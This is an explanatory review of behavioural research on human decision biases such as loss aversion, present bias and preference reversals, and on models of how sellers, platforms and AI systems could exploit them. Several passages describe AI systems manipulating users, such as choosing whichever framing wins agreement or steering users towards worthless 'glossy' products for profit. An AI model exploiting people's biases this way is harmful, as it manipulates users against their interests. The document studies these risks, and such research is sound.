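# Human decision biases that AI systems could exploit: what the behavioural evidence shows

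## Biases, exploitation and what has to be shown

A decision bias is a predictable way in which people's judgements or choices depart from a stated standard of rational choice. Psychologists and economists have described dozens of them since the 1970s. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain (loss aversion). They also let one choice influence the next when the task gives no reason for it, and they trust strangers in patterns that a partner can learn.

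This research can now also be applied to learned systems, which is software whose behaviour comes from data or from training by reward rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include chatbots and the programs that rank social media feeds. Such systems draw on records of what people click, buy and answer. If people err in regular ways, the records contain those patterns, and a system rewarded for sales or attention could end up using them against the people who supplied the records, even if nobody planned it.

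Whether AI systems exploit human decision biases is partly a question about software and partly an older question about people, which is still open because psychologists disagree about how many of the biases are mistakes.

### Heuristics, biases and the standard behind them

A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement or choice that ignores some of the available information. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the article that set the pattern for the field, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) illustrated the idea with eyesight. People judge distance partly by clarity, so blurrier objects seem farther away. The rule mostly works because distant things do look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. Anyone who knows the rule and the weather can predict the direction of the next error, and this predictability makes a bias useful to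 someone who wants to profit from it.

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) defines a bias as a systematic discrepancy between people's average judgement and a true value or norm. Someone whose overestimates and underestimates cancel out therefore makes errors but has no bias.

For distances, a tape measure supplies the true value. For choices there is no tape measure, so researchers use a norm, which has two parts. Preferences should be consistent: a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and the ranking should not change with the way someone asks for it. And people should maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and taking the option with the highest sum. Here are two gambles that the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic used in 1971, with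 a dollar counted as one unit of worth:

- 35/36 chance to win $4, 1/36 chance to lose $1: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86
- 11/36 chance to win $16, 25/36 chance to lose $1.50: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

The two gambles are worth almost the same, so under the norm a cautious person can prefer the safe one and a bold person the risky one, but each must rank them the same way when choosing and when naming a price. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) recounts that many people would rather play the safe gamble yet put a higher price on the risky one. Researchers call this a preference reversal.

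### When a departure is not a mistake

On the heuristics-and-biases view, which Tversky and Kahneman founded, heuristics generally serve people well but sometimes lead them into "severe and systematic errors". One of their experiments supports this view about as well as any. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times higher in the first condition, but the answers were essentially the same in both. For one sketch, written to give no hint of profession, participants put the chance at 50 per cent in both conditions.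 Without any sketch, people used the proportions correctly, and it is hard to see how an uninformative sketch could justify ignoring them.

Gigerenzer represents the other main view, ecological rationality, which holds that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it. He accepts that people make errors but argues that researchers often pick the wrong norm and then blame the mind for not meeting it. For example, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people think a mixed-looking sequence of heads and tails is more likely than an orderly one, although any exact sequence of six tosses has the same chance. Gigerenzer asks instead whether three heads in a row or two heads and then a tail is more likely to appear somewhere in four tosses. The mixed string is more likely, because four of the 16 possible sequences contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads.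 Over 20 tosses, the chance of seeing four heads in a row is about 50 per cent, and the chance of seeing three heads followed by a tail is about 75 per cent.

Gigerenzer is right about the mathematics, and a person who watches for short patterns in a long sequence of events has learnt something true. The intuition is wrong only when the pattern is as long as the whole sequence. His argument therefore shortens the list of biases, but he grants that expecting a tail because three heads have just come up is a true fallacy.

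A further objection is that the norm applies only to some decisions. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024), himself a participant in the dispute, points out that Leonard Savage, who gave subjective expected utility its axioms, thought the theory binding only in "small worlds", where a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. A laboratory gamble meets these conditions, but choosing a pension or an evening's reading does not, so the theory gives no clear optimum from which to measure a departure. Researchers who study decisions outside the laboratory therefore need another measure of harm, such as money, health or what people say they want on reflection.

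The dispute over whether biases are errors matters less for exploitation than one might expect. Patients seem more likely to agree to an operation when a surgeon says that 90 per cent of people survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 per cent die. Gigerenzer counts this attention to wording as intelligence, because speakers who choose the hopeful phrasing often mean to recommend the option, and listeners take the hint. That is reasonable as long as the speaker is honest, but a system that picks whichever phrasing gets a yes can send the same hint when it is false. An exploiter needs people to respond predictably, and a sensible response serves as well as a foolish one if the exploiter controls the circumstances that made it sensible.

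### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and exploitation

Only some forms of influence are objectionable. A pharmacist who tells a customer that the cheaper pill contains the same ingredient is using rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as influence through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny.

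A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options or their prices. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level and still sells cake at the same price.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. A friend who has run out of arguments for going to a party and makes you feel guilty for staying at home is manipulating you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an influential proposal to define manipulation as hidden influence. It also discusses a problem with this definition, which is that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though both are hard to miss. Philosophers disagree, too, about when a nudge becomes manipulative. Defenders of nudging say that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put its food somewhere.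 Critics reply that this does not justify every kind of influence, just as unavoidable jostling on a packed train does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival out of the door.

Exploitation means using a regularity in someone's choices to gain something at that person's expense. For example, a gym owner exploits forgetfulness by selling automatically renewing memberships and counting on members forgetting to cancel. Exploitation depends on who gains and who loses, whereas manipulation depends on how the influence works, so either can occur without the other. A parent who manipulates a child into taking medicine may take nothing from the child. A dealer can exploit an uninformed seller without influencing anyone, simply by paying the low price the seller asks.

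Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make a similar distinction in their evaluation of chatbots. They separate process harm, the damage done by subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which arises when the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests. Their proxy for outcome harm is any change in belief or behaviour relative to a comparison group. They acknowledge that this measure also picks up honest persuasion.

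### Four claims

To show that AI systems can use biases against people, the evidence has to support four claims, each with its own burden of proof:

1. The regularity exists. People depart from the standard in the same direction time after time, and other researchers find it too.
2. Someone can predict it, for people or occasions that played no part in building the model.
3. An algorithm can steer people by it, so that they choose differently because of what the algorithm did.
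4. People lose by it in real settings. They end up poorer, sicker, worse informed or further from what they want.

None of these guarantees the next. A pattern in the average may reveal little about any one person, and a model that fits old choices closely may fail to predict new ones. Gigerenzer cites a review in which economists looked at fifty years of evidence on utility functions and rated their power to predict new data as "poor-to-nonexistent". Accurate prediction does not guarantee control either. A shop's software may predict to the minute when a commuter will buy coffee and still be unable to sell her a second cup. Even if an algorithm does steer someone's choice, that person may be no worse off.

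A system can also predict people well without serving them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes what people do, what they prefer and what they value, and argues that systems trained on clicks favour fast, reactive behaviour because it is the easiest to predict. Her article is a position paper without new data, but the distinction is useful even if her argument about these systems turns out to be wrong.

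Preference reversals show how the first claim can hold while the last fails. A woman with $2 might prefer lottery ticket A to ticket B, but price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, which puts her $3 in debt. He offers to swap it for A, and she accepts because she prefers A. He then buys A back at her price of $3, leaving her with no ticket and no money. If she is willing to repeat these trades, the trader can use her as a money pump, making a small profit each time.

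Few studies have tested this theory. Arkes and colleagues reviewed 1,036 articles on such reversals and found only four that tested whether people lost anything by them. In those studies, participants learned to avoid the reversals when experimenters traded against them. In one study, a third of choices showed a reversal at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, a group that began with 55 reversals was down to one after three trades.

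This is good evidence that people learn from losses that are quick, visible and repeated, but much weaker evidence that they are safe. In an experiment with real money but no trader to punish the inconsistency, reversals did not diminish over six rounds. A system that took a little from each of a million people, once, would give none of them repeated losses to learn from. Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none.

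Some evidence, however, suggests that inconsistency in the laboratory is related to life outside it. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) scored people on how consistent their choices were in a large experiment and compared the scores with household wealth. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This doesn't establish that consistency increases wealth, because wealth may make careful choosing easier, or something else may produce both.

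### What each kind of study can establish

A mathematical argument can prove that a person with a given habit would lose to a given opponent, but experiments are needed to show whether such people exist. A randomised laboratory experiment can show that a regularity in behaviour exists and what causes it, though usually with small stakes and no opponent trying to profit. To show that choices are predictable, researchers need to test a model on choices they did not use to build it. The cleanest evidence that people can be steered comes from experiments that compare people facing a steering algorithm with people facing a neutral program. A steering algorithm sets rewards, information or timing to move people towards a target choice. Even in these experiments, whether steering makes participants worse off depends on whether the experimenters made the target choice a bad one.

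Akbulut and colleagues argue that a chatbot's attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a benchmark that scores only the chatbot's output can count attempts but not successes. Tests with simulated users are useful only to the extent that those users behave like real ones. Simulations of training have the same limit. They can show that rewarding software for clicks or approval is enough to make it exploitative, given how the simulated people behave. Field data are needed to show real losses. A field trial with random assignment can show that the system caused a loss, while records of a deployed product usually can't rule out other explanations.

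Two measures of effect size recur in this literature. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. If an algorithm raises the share of people who pick an option from 50 to 70 per cent, the effect is 20 percentage points. Cohen's d, used for quantities such as money or ratings, is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around the mean. If one group gives $12 on average and the other $10, with a standard deviation of $10, d is 0.2, which researchers by convention call small. At that size, a random member of the first group gives more than a random member of the second only about 56 per cent of the time. At 0.8, which counts as large, the figure is about 71 per cent. A company with a billion users can earn a lot of money from a small effect that each user would barely notice.

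Published effects also tend to be too large because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, a problem called publication bias. Suppose the true effect is a d of 0.2 and many teams each test it with 25 people per group. A difference has to reach roughly 0.57 to be statistically significant. If only significant results are published, every study that finds the effect in the right direction will report at least that value, almost three times the true effect. Researchers are poor judges of this danger. Tversky and Kahneman reported that even experienced research psychologists trusted small samples too much and greatly overestimated how often their results would replicate. Publication bias may also have hidden reassuring evidence about harm. Arkes and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have looked for harm from inconsistency, found none and struggled to publish.

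## Theory of when a bias lets someone else profit

The trader who swapped lottery tickets until his customer had neither ticket nor money relied on a clash between her prices and her choices. The textbook money pump needs only a ranking that runs in a circle. Suppose Ana would rather go on holiday to Athens than to Bruges, to Bruges than to Cork, and to Cork than to Athens, and will pay $10 for any swap she likes. She holds a ticket to Cork, and a travel agent who knows her ranking makes three offers:

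1. Bruges for Cork. She pays $10.
2. Athens for Bruges. She pays $10.
3. Cork for Athens. She pays $10.

Ana now has the ticket she started with and $30 less, and the agent can begin again.

The agent can do this only if Ana keeps trading, judges each offer as if no other would follow, and keeps the same ranking after she has seen what it costs her. If she knows that exactly these three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. Once she held Athens, she would pay for Cork, so accepting Athens at the second offer means paying another $20 and ending up with Cork. She would rather keep Bruges, so she makes the first swap and refuses the second, having spent $10 on a ticket she likes better than her old one.

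Philosophers have designed other pumps for people who look ahead. Say Ana holds Athens, and the agent asks for $10 to leave her alone. If she declines, he will offer her Bruges for Athens as a free and final swap. If she declines that too, he will offer her Cork for Athens, also free. She knows she would accept Cork, so the second offer would be a choice between Bruges and Cork, and she would take Bruges. She therefore expects to end up with Bruges unless she pays, so she pays if Athens is worth over $10 more to her than Bruges. Yet she could have kept Athens for nothing by refusing all three offers.

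Ana can escape even this if she resolves to refuse every offer and sticks to it. Her ranking is still circular, but she loses nothing and the agent earns nothing from her. Whether it is rational to keep such a resolution when she is offered a ticket she prefers is disputed. Experience can also protect people, as it did in the trading experiments that Arkes and colleagues reviewed.

### What a pump would yield

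Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, worked out how much money a trader could take from ordinary shoppers in this way. Suppose that in June coffee costs $3 and cereal $2, and a household buys three packs of coffee and one of cereal for $11. In July the prices are swapped, and it buys one pack of coffee and three of cereal, again for $11. Each month it could have bought the other month's basket for $9, so it has chosen each basket over the other when it could afford both. A trader who bought each basket at the other month's prices, for $9, and sold it to the household for $11 would make $2 on each.

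The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the household spent. With p₁ and p₂ for the two months' prices and x₁ and x₂ for the baskets:

MPI = [(p₁·x₁ − p₁·x₂) + (p₂·x₂ − p₂·x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here that is $4 / $22, or 18 per cent. For longer circles of baskets the sum has more terms.

The data are checkout-scanner records of food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city from June 1991 to June 1993. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at least once. The index averaged about 6 per cent, or $12.80 at the average monthly food bill of $213. That loss applies to each circle of inconsistent purchases, not to each month, and the median household had only three circles in two years. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher scores.

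Some of the inconsistency may not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices and could see a coupon only when a household redeemed it, so they tested whether price errors as large as typical coupon discounts could have made perfectly consistent shoppers look inconsistent. Such errors could explain every violation. The test's design favours this result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its size before the test ruled out that explanation for even 5 per cent of the violations. They also found that simulated households choosing at random were inconsistent far less often than the real ones, in only three or four cases out of 494, so a count of violations is evidently a poor guide to how badly people choose.

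The trader is also imaginary, because he would need to know each household's purchases in advance and trade at no cost. He would have to find the circles as well, and 26 four-week periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. Echenique and colleagues checked only circles of up to four baskets. A comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* showed that computing the mean or median index is impractical on large datasets. For groceries, 6 per cent therefore seems a high estimate of what a real trader could take.

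### Present bias

Few people rank holidays in a circle, but many want different things at different times. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists usually write it with two discount factors:

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

In this formula, c₀ is what a person consumes today, c₁ is what she consumes tomorrow, and u gives the worth of each amount to her. The factor δ (delta) is ordinary discounting, which grows with the delay. The factor β (beta) applies equally to everything after today. With β = 1 there is no present bias. With β = ½ and δ = 1, tomorrow and next year both count half as much as today. When she compares two future dates, β applies to both and cancels, so she plans patiently. She then breaks the plan when the earlier date arrives, because β now applies only to the later one.

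A sophisticated person knows that she will do this. A naive one expects her future self to have a β of 1.

Suppose Ben is naive, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Each gym visit gives him health benefits worth $40 later. A visit takes effort he values at $5 on five days a month and $25 on another five, and he can't go on the other days. He can pay $10 a visit or a flat fee of $70 at the end of the month. When he signs up, the effort, payment and health benefits are all in the future. All ten visits look worthwhile even at $10 each, since he expects to gain $40 − $25 − $10 = $5 on the hard days. Ten single visits would cost $100, so he chooses the flat fee.

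On the day, the effort is immediate and the health benefit counts for only $20. Ben goes on the five easy days and stays at home on the hard ones, so he has paid $14 a visit. With single tickets he would have made the same five visits for $50, so his choice of contract has cost him $20. A sophisticated man with the same β would have foreseen five visits and bought the tickets, so Ben's loss comes from his wrong forecast rather than from impatience itself.

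*Contract Design and Self Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) derives the contracts that earn a firm the most from customers like Ben. The firm charges less than cost per use for things that are unpleasant now and useful later, such as exercise, and makes its money on the fixed fee. It charges more than cost for things that are pleasant now and expensive later, such as credit card spending. In both cases it makes leaving difficult and puts fees late in the contract. In the model, present bias lowers welfare only for naive customers. Ben's month looks much like the gym records in *Overestimating Self-Control*, where DellaVigna and Malmendier report that members paying over $70 a month came 4.8 times a month on average, at more than $17 per expected visit, when they could have paid $10 per visit.

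### Whether competition protects people

Laibson (2018), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, uses an example about apples to argue that competition can protect people from their mistaken beliefs. If you wrongly believe that an apple will save your life, you might be willing to pay $10 million for one, but competing shops will sell it to you at the usual price. Your mistake becomes expensive only if you believe that the apple must come from one particular farm, because that farmer then has no competitor.

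A trader can also profit from present bias. In Laibson's example, a customer gives all future consumption half the weight of consumption today (β = ½) and does not discount it further for delay (δ = 1). She is naive, meaning she does not expect to be impatient again tomorrow. Her utility each day is the natural logarithm of her consumption, and she owns claims to 3 units today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. A single trader offers to even out her claims for the two later days, keeping a little for himself. She accepts because today she weights those two days equally. Tomorrow she is impatient again and gives him a little more of her consumption to undo the trade.

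| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A customer who deals with a single trader ends up with less on every day and loses 5.6 per cent of her 6 units. When traders compete for her business, they offer better terms and she ends up back where she began. A sophisticated customer avoids the loss even with a single trader.

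Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved more generally that no consumer in a competitive economy makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, whatever she wrongly believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another, so it doesn't cover habits and addictions. The 2004 version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) also considered markets where trading itself costs money. A consumer can be at risk there, but plausibly only if she misjudges her own future behaviour.

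Under the theorem, people keep their wealth but can still end up worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, a customer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days and trades in a competitive market until she has 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so nobody has taken anything from her. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) describes a case where competition fails to protect even people's money. In its example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, unless they go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid them. Some guests don't know about the extras when they book.

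Suppose 60 guests in 100 are unaware. The hotel expects to earn $12 in extras from the average guest, so competition pushes the room price down to $88. Unaware guests pay $108 including extras. Aware guests pay $88 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, for a total of $98. Suppose a rival then opens, charges $100 with free parking, and advertises the first hotel's extra charges. Guests who miss the advertisement choose the $88 room because it looks cheaper. Guests who read it become aware, and they also choose the $88 room because avoiding the extras brings their total to $98. The campaign wins the rival no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it holds even when advertising is free.

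If only 40 guests in 100 are unaware of the extras, the room costs $92, and a guest who avoids the extras pays $102 in total, which is more than the honest hotel charges. The honest hotel is cheaper for these guests whenever the unaware share is below the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10 / $20, or half the guests.

Hardly anyone gains much from this arrangement. Under perfect competition the hotel makes no profit. The unaware guests overpay by $8 each, or $480 in total, and that money goes to the 40 aware guests as cheaper rooms. The trouble the aware guests go to offsets $400 of that gain.

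The two results differ because the sellers compete for different things. In Laibson and Yariv's economy, they compete over every trade as the customer makes it. She can see the price, and her only mistakes are about herself. Hotels compete for the booking, and by the time an unaware guest sees the price of parking, she has only one seller to deal with. Competition protects people from overpaying when they notice the price while they can still go elsewhere. Many real purchases, such as printers and bank accounts, look more like the hotel booking. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

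Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade as customers learn about it. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms can invent another fee.

### Sellers who can tell who is naive

The hotel sets one price because it can't tell its guests apart. In *Naïveté-based discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) asked what happens when sellers have outside information about who is naive and tailor their offers to it. This differs from ordinary price discrimination because the sellers use information about people's mistakes rather than their preferences.

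Their answer depends on which customers' trades involve waste. In the hotel example, only the aware guests waste anything, and Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that perfect information maximises total welfare in such cases. If competing hotels could identify every guest, unaware guests would pay $80 for the room and $20 for extras, aware guests would get a transparent $100 deal, and nobody would waste effort. Unaware guests would pay $8 less than before and aware guests $2 more.

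Imperfect information often makes things worse. In the earlier market, where 40 of 100 guests are unaware, hotels have no reason to hide anything. Suppose some data let them pick out a group of 40 guests, of whom 32 are unaware. Hiding the extras from that group is profitable again, so its eight aware members go to $80 of trouble in total that nobody had to take before, and the unaware ones overpay by $4 each. Real customer data are surely imperfect in this way.

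Heidhues and Kőszegi's main example is lending to people with present bias. Naive borrowers underestimate how much interest they will pay, so lenders extend more credit than is good for society. In this market, lending to naive and sophisticated borrowers alike involves waste. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Naivete-Based Discrimination*, they stated that better information about borrowers' β or their naivety always lowers welfare in this market. The published version adds a fairly weak condition. In markets where only trades with naive customers involve waste, the information does not change total welfare.

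### A platform that learns what looks good

In these models the seller already knows what customers get wrong. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that learns this from data on other users. The platform offers a user one product at a time, each either good (worth 1 per period) or bad (worth 0). A bad product eventually disappoints her, and because good products never do, she then knows it is bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that for a while they show no sign of being bad. The paper's examples include mobile games that let new players win early and then sell them in-game purchases.

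The user knows that glossy products exist. After each period without disappointment, she raises her estimate by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that the product is glossy. The platform charges her exactly what she currently expects the product to be worth.

Before the platform has its data, it knows no more than the consumer does. It offers the product she thinks is best and moves to the next one when that product disappoints. She sometimes overpays and sometimes gets a bargain, and on average she breaks even.

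With data on similar users, the platform learns which products are glossy at the start. It doesn't learn anything else about their quality. Suppose half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user pays 0.50 at first, and as long as nothing goes wrong the price climbs towards 0.67. The platform can now choose between two products that look the same to her:

- One that isn't glossy, which has a two-thirds chance of being good. If it is bad, the user may find out at any time and stop paying.
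- One that is glossy, and so certainly worthless. While the gloss lasts she can't find out, and the price keeps rising.

If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more from the worthless product. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that its data then raise its profit but lower both the user's welfare and total welfare. If the gloss wears off quickly, a glossy product soon disappoints, so the platform uses its data to steer the user towards better ones, and everyone gains.

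Having more products to choose from makes the harmful case worse. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten. The proof covers cases where the gloss is long-lasting and all the products look about equally promising to the user at the start.

The result depends on a single mistake. The user doesn't realise that the platform knows which products are glossy, so she infers nothing from what it shows her. If she did realise it, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a warning, and in the simplest such equilibrium the platform could make no use of its data. Acemoglu and colleagues think the mistake is realistic because most people don't know what platforms can infer, but they leave open whether it would persist as users got used to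 such platforms. The model also has only one platform. Acemoglu and colleagues include competition among their policy suggestions, but their theorems don't establish whether a rival would protect the user or run into the curse of debiasing.

### The missing numbers

These models take as inputs the quantities that decide the outcome: the share of guests who overlook the extras, the strength of present bias, and the time it takes for gloss to wear off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users lose whenever the gloss wears off more slowly than some threshold rate, but theory alone can't establish whether the gloss on a real game or gadget wears off that slowly.

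Modest changes in such inputs can make a serious loss trivial. With β = ½, Laibson's customer lost 5.6 per cent of her wealth to the single trader. If her β were 0.9 and she started from the claims that competing traders would leave her with (2.14, 2.03 and 1.83 units), the same two trades would cost her less than 0.2 per cent.

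## Experiments on loss aversion, framing and anchoring

Researchers have repeatedly estimated the strength of loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on a person's reference point, which is what they compare the outcome with. An employee who expects a $1,000 bonus may count a $600 bonus as a loss of $400, while a colleague who expects nothing counts it as a gain of $600. A seller can therefore make an offer look better or worse by changing what customers compare it with, even if its terms stay the same.

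### The value function

Expected utility theory sets out how a consistent person would choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed a rival account of how people actually choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the account and put numbers to it. Their value function gives the worth, v, of a change of x dollars from the reference point:

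- for gains: v(x) = x^α
- for losses: v(x) = −λ(−x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) controls the curvature. At 1 every dollar matters equally, and below 1 each further dollar matters less than the last. The multiplier λ (lambda) measures the strength of loss aversion, and λ = 1 means gains and losses weigh the same. Tversky and Kahneman let the exponent differ between gains and losses, but the median was 0.88 for both. The median λ was 2.25.

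With these numbers, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 units and a gain of $200 is worth 105.9, slightly less than twice as much. A loss of $100 is worth −129.5.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and moderate or high ones smaller. Using the 1992 median estimates, the weight on a 50% chance is 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses.

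### Measuring λ

Researchers estimate λ from mixed gambles, in which a person can either win or lose, because in a choice between two losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. They hold the possible loss fixed and vary the possible gain until the person is indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. If values are linear (α = 1) and the person gives equal weight to both outcomes of a 50–50 gamble, indifference at a gain of G and a loss of L means that ½G = ½λL, so λ = G/L.

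Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford in three one-hour sessions. These are the median answers for even gambles:

| Possible loss | Gain required | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | 2.44 |
| $50 | $101 | 2.02 |
| $100 | $202 | 2.02 |
| $150 | $280 | 1.87 |

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people demand large gains to offset possible losses because they are loss averse or because they dislike risk in general. They started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, then raised the possible loss to $50 and asked how large the win would have to be to make the new gamble as attractive as the old one. The median answer was $112, so participants wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in losses. A parallel problem added $70 to both outcomes of the starting gamble, making it an even chance of winning $50 or $120. When the lower prize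 fell by $30, participants wanted only $29 more on the higher one. The asymmetry disappeared when no outcome was a loss, which a general dislike of risk would not explain.

The figure of 2.25 is less reliable than its fame suggests. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the whole model to each participant's choices and took the median of each parameter separately. Together, those medians imply that a person needs a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median participant asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman interpreted the direct answers as a coefficient of about 2.

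Tversky and Kahneman paid participants a flat $25 and never had them play the gambles. They defended this by citing an experiment with several hundred people, in which those who played a gamble for real answered much like those who did not. When participants priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between the first and second set of prices averaged only 0.55. One answer is therefore a poor guide to how a particular person will choose next time, and anyone hoping to exploit individuals would need many answers to tell them apart.

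### What later estimates found

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The estimated mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That interval excludes both 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and the widely cited estimate of 2.25.

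Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower mean of 1.31. They used only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them.

Assuming linear values, these are the gains that a person would need before accepting an even chance of losing $100:

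- λ = 2.25: $225
- λ = 1.96: $196
- λ = 1.31: $131

The meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues averaged published estimates as they stood, although research teams had used different formulas and different kinds of question. Walasek and colleagues removed the differences in formula, but their sample was small and depended on which researchers shared their data. They also left out studies that adapted each question to the previous answer. Neither method is clearly better, so a reasonable range for the average loss aversion coefficient is about 1.3 to 2.

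The average λ also overstates the typical participant's loss aversion. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version of the larger study, has 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, evidently because a few people with extreme values pull the mean up.

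Loss aversion also varies between studies. Brown and colleagues' preferred model estimates a standard deviation of 0.74 between papers, which implies that the underlying λ in a new study could easily fall anywhere between 0.9 and 3.8. The narrow interval around 1.955 applies only to the average across the literature, so it can't be used to predict λ for a new group of people. Recorded study features, such as the type of participant and reward, explained only 14 per cent of the variation.

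Publication bias could have inflated the average. Brown and colleagues found that unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also found that many of the imprecise published estimates were large and few were small. Some of this imbalance would occur without publication bias, because λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Their correction for unpublished work would bring the mean no lower than about 1.7, still well above the figure from Walasek and colleagues.

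More recent work suggests that the disagreement comes partly from how studies measure preferences. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters, from about 52,000 participants. The averages fitted the theory's account of curvature and decision weights, but the estimates varied enormously between studies, and the details of a study's experiment and measurement were the best predictors of its result. The method should matter less if people have fixed preferences that experiments simply measure.

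Loss aversion may also vary with age. In a conference poster, *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion*, Gupta and Mukherjee (2025) pooled five datasets with 1,120 people and found that loss aversion was lowest at around age 51 and higher among both younger and older adults.

### The dispute over small stakes and context

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that loss aversion appears in some environments and is not a general feature of people. They argued that much of the supposed evidence shows only that people tend to stay with what they have. Eldad Yechiam reexamined the early studies behind the idea and argued that they gave little support for loss aversion when sums were small.

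Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, identified six features of an experiment that make people look more loss averse:

- The safe option is the status quo, so that refusing the gamble means doing nothing.
- The choice that loss aversion predicts is also the one most likely to leave people with a gain.
- The payoffs are large numbers, whatever they are worth.
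- The stakes are high.
- Very attractive gambles appear alongside ordinary ones and make the ordinary ones look poor.
- The experiment is long and gives no feedback.

Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the range of gains and losses participants saw during an experiment could eliminate loss aversion or even reverse it. According to one theory, people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen recently. If losses go up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $20 loss is the largest on offer while a $20 gain is middling, so the loss should seem bigger. With the ranges reversed, the gain should seem bigger. The estimates of λ moved as this theory predicted.

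Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that the groups had seen different sets of gambles, so their values of λ weren't comparable. Walasek and Stewart conceded the point, which was sound. They then compared how often each group accepted the gambles that both had seen, without fitting any model, and still found a strong effect of the range.

In 2020, Kellen Mrkva and colleagues reported loss aversion, even for small amounts, in five samples totalling 17,720 people. People who knew more about the subject of the decision were less loss averse. Critics responded in 2022 that studies of this kind used methods that bias the results towards loss aversion.

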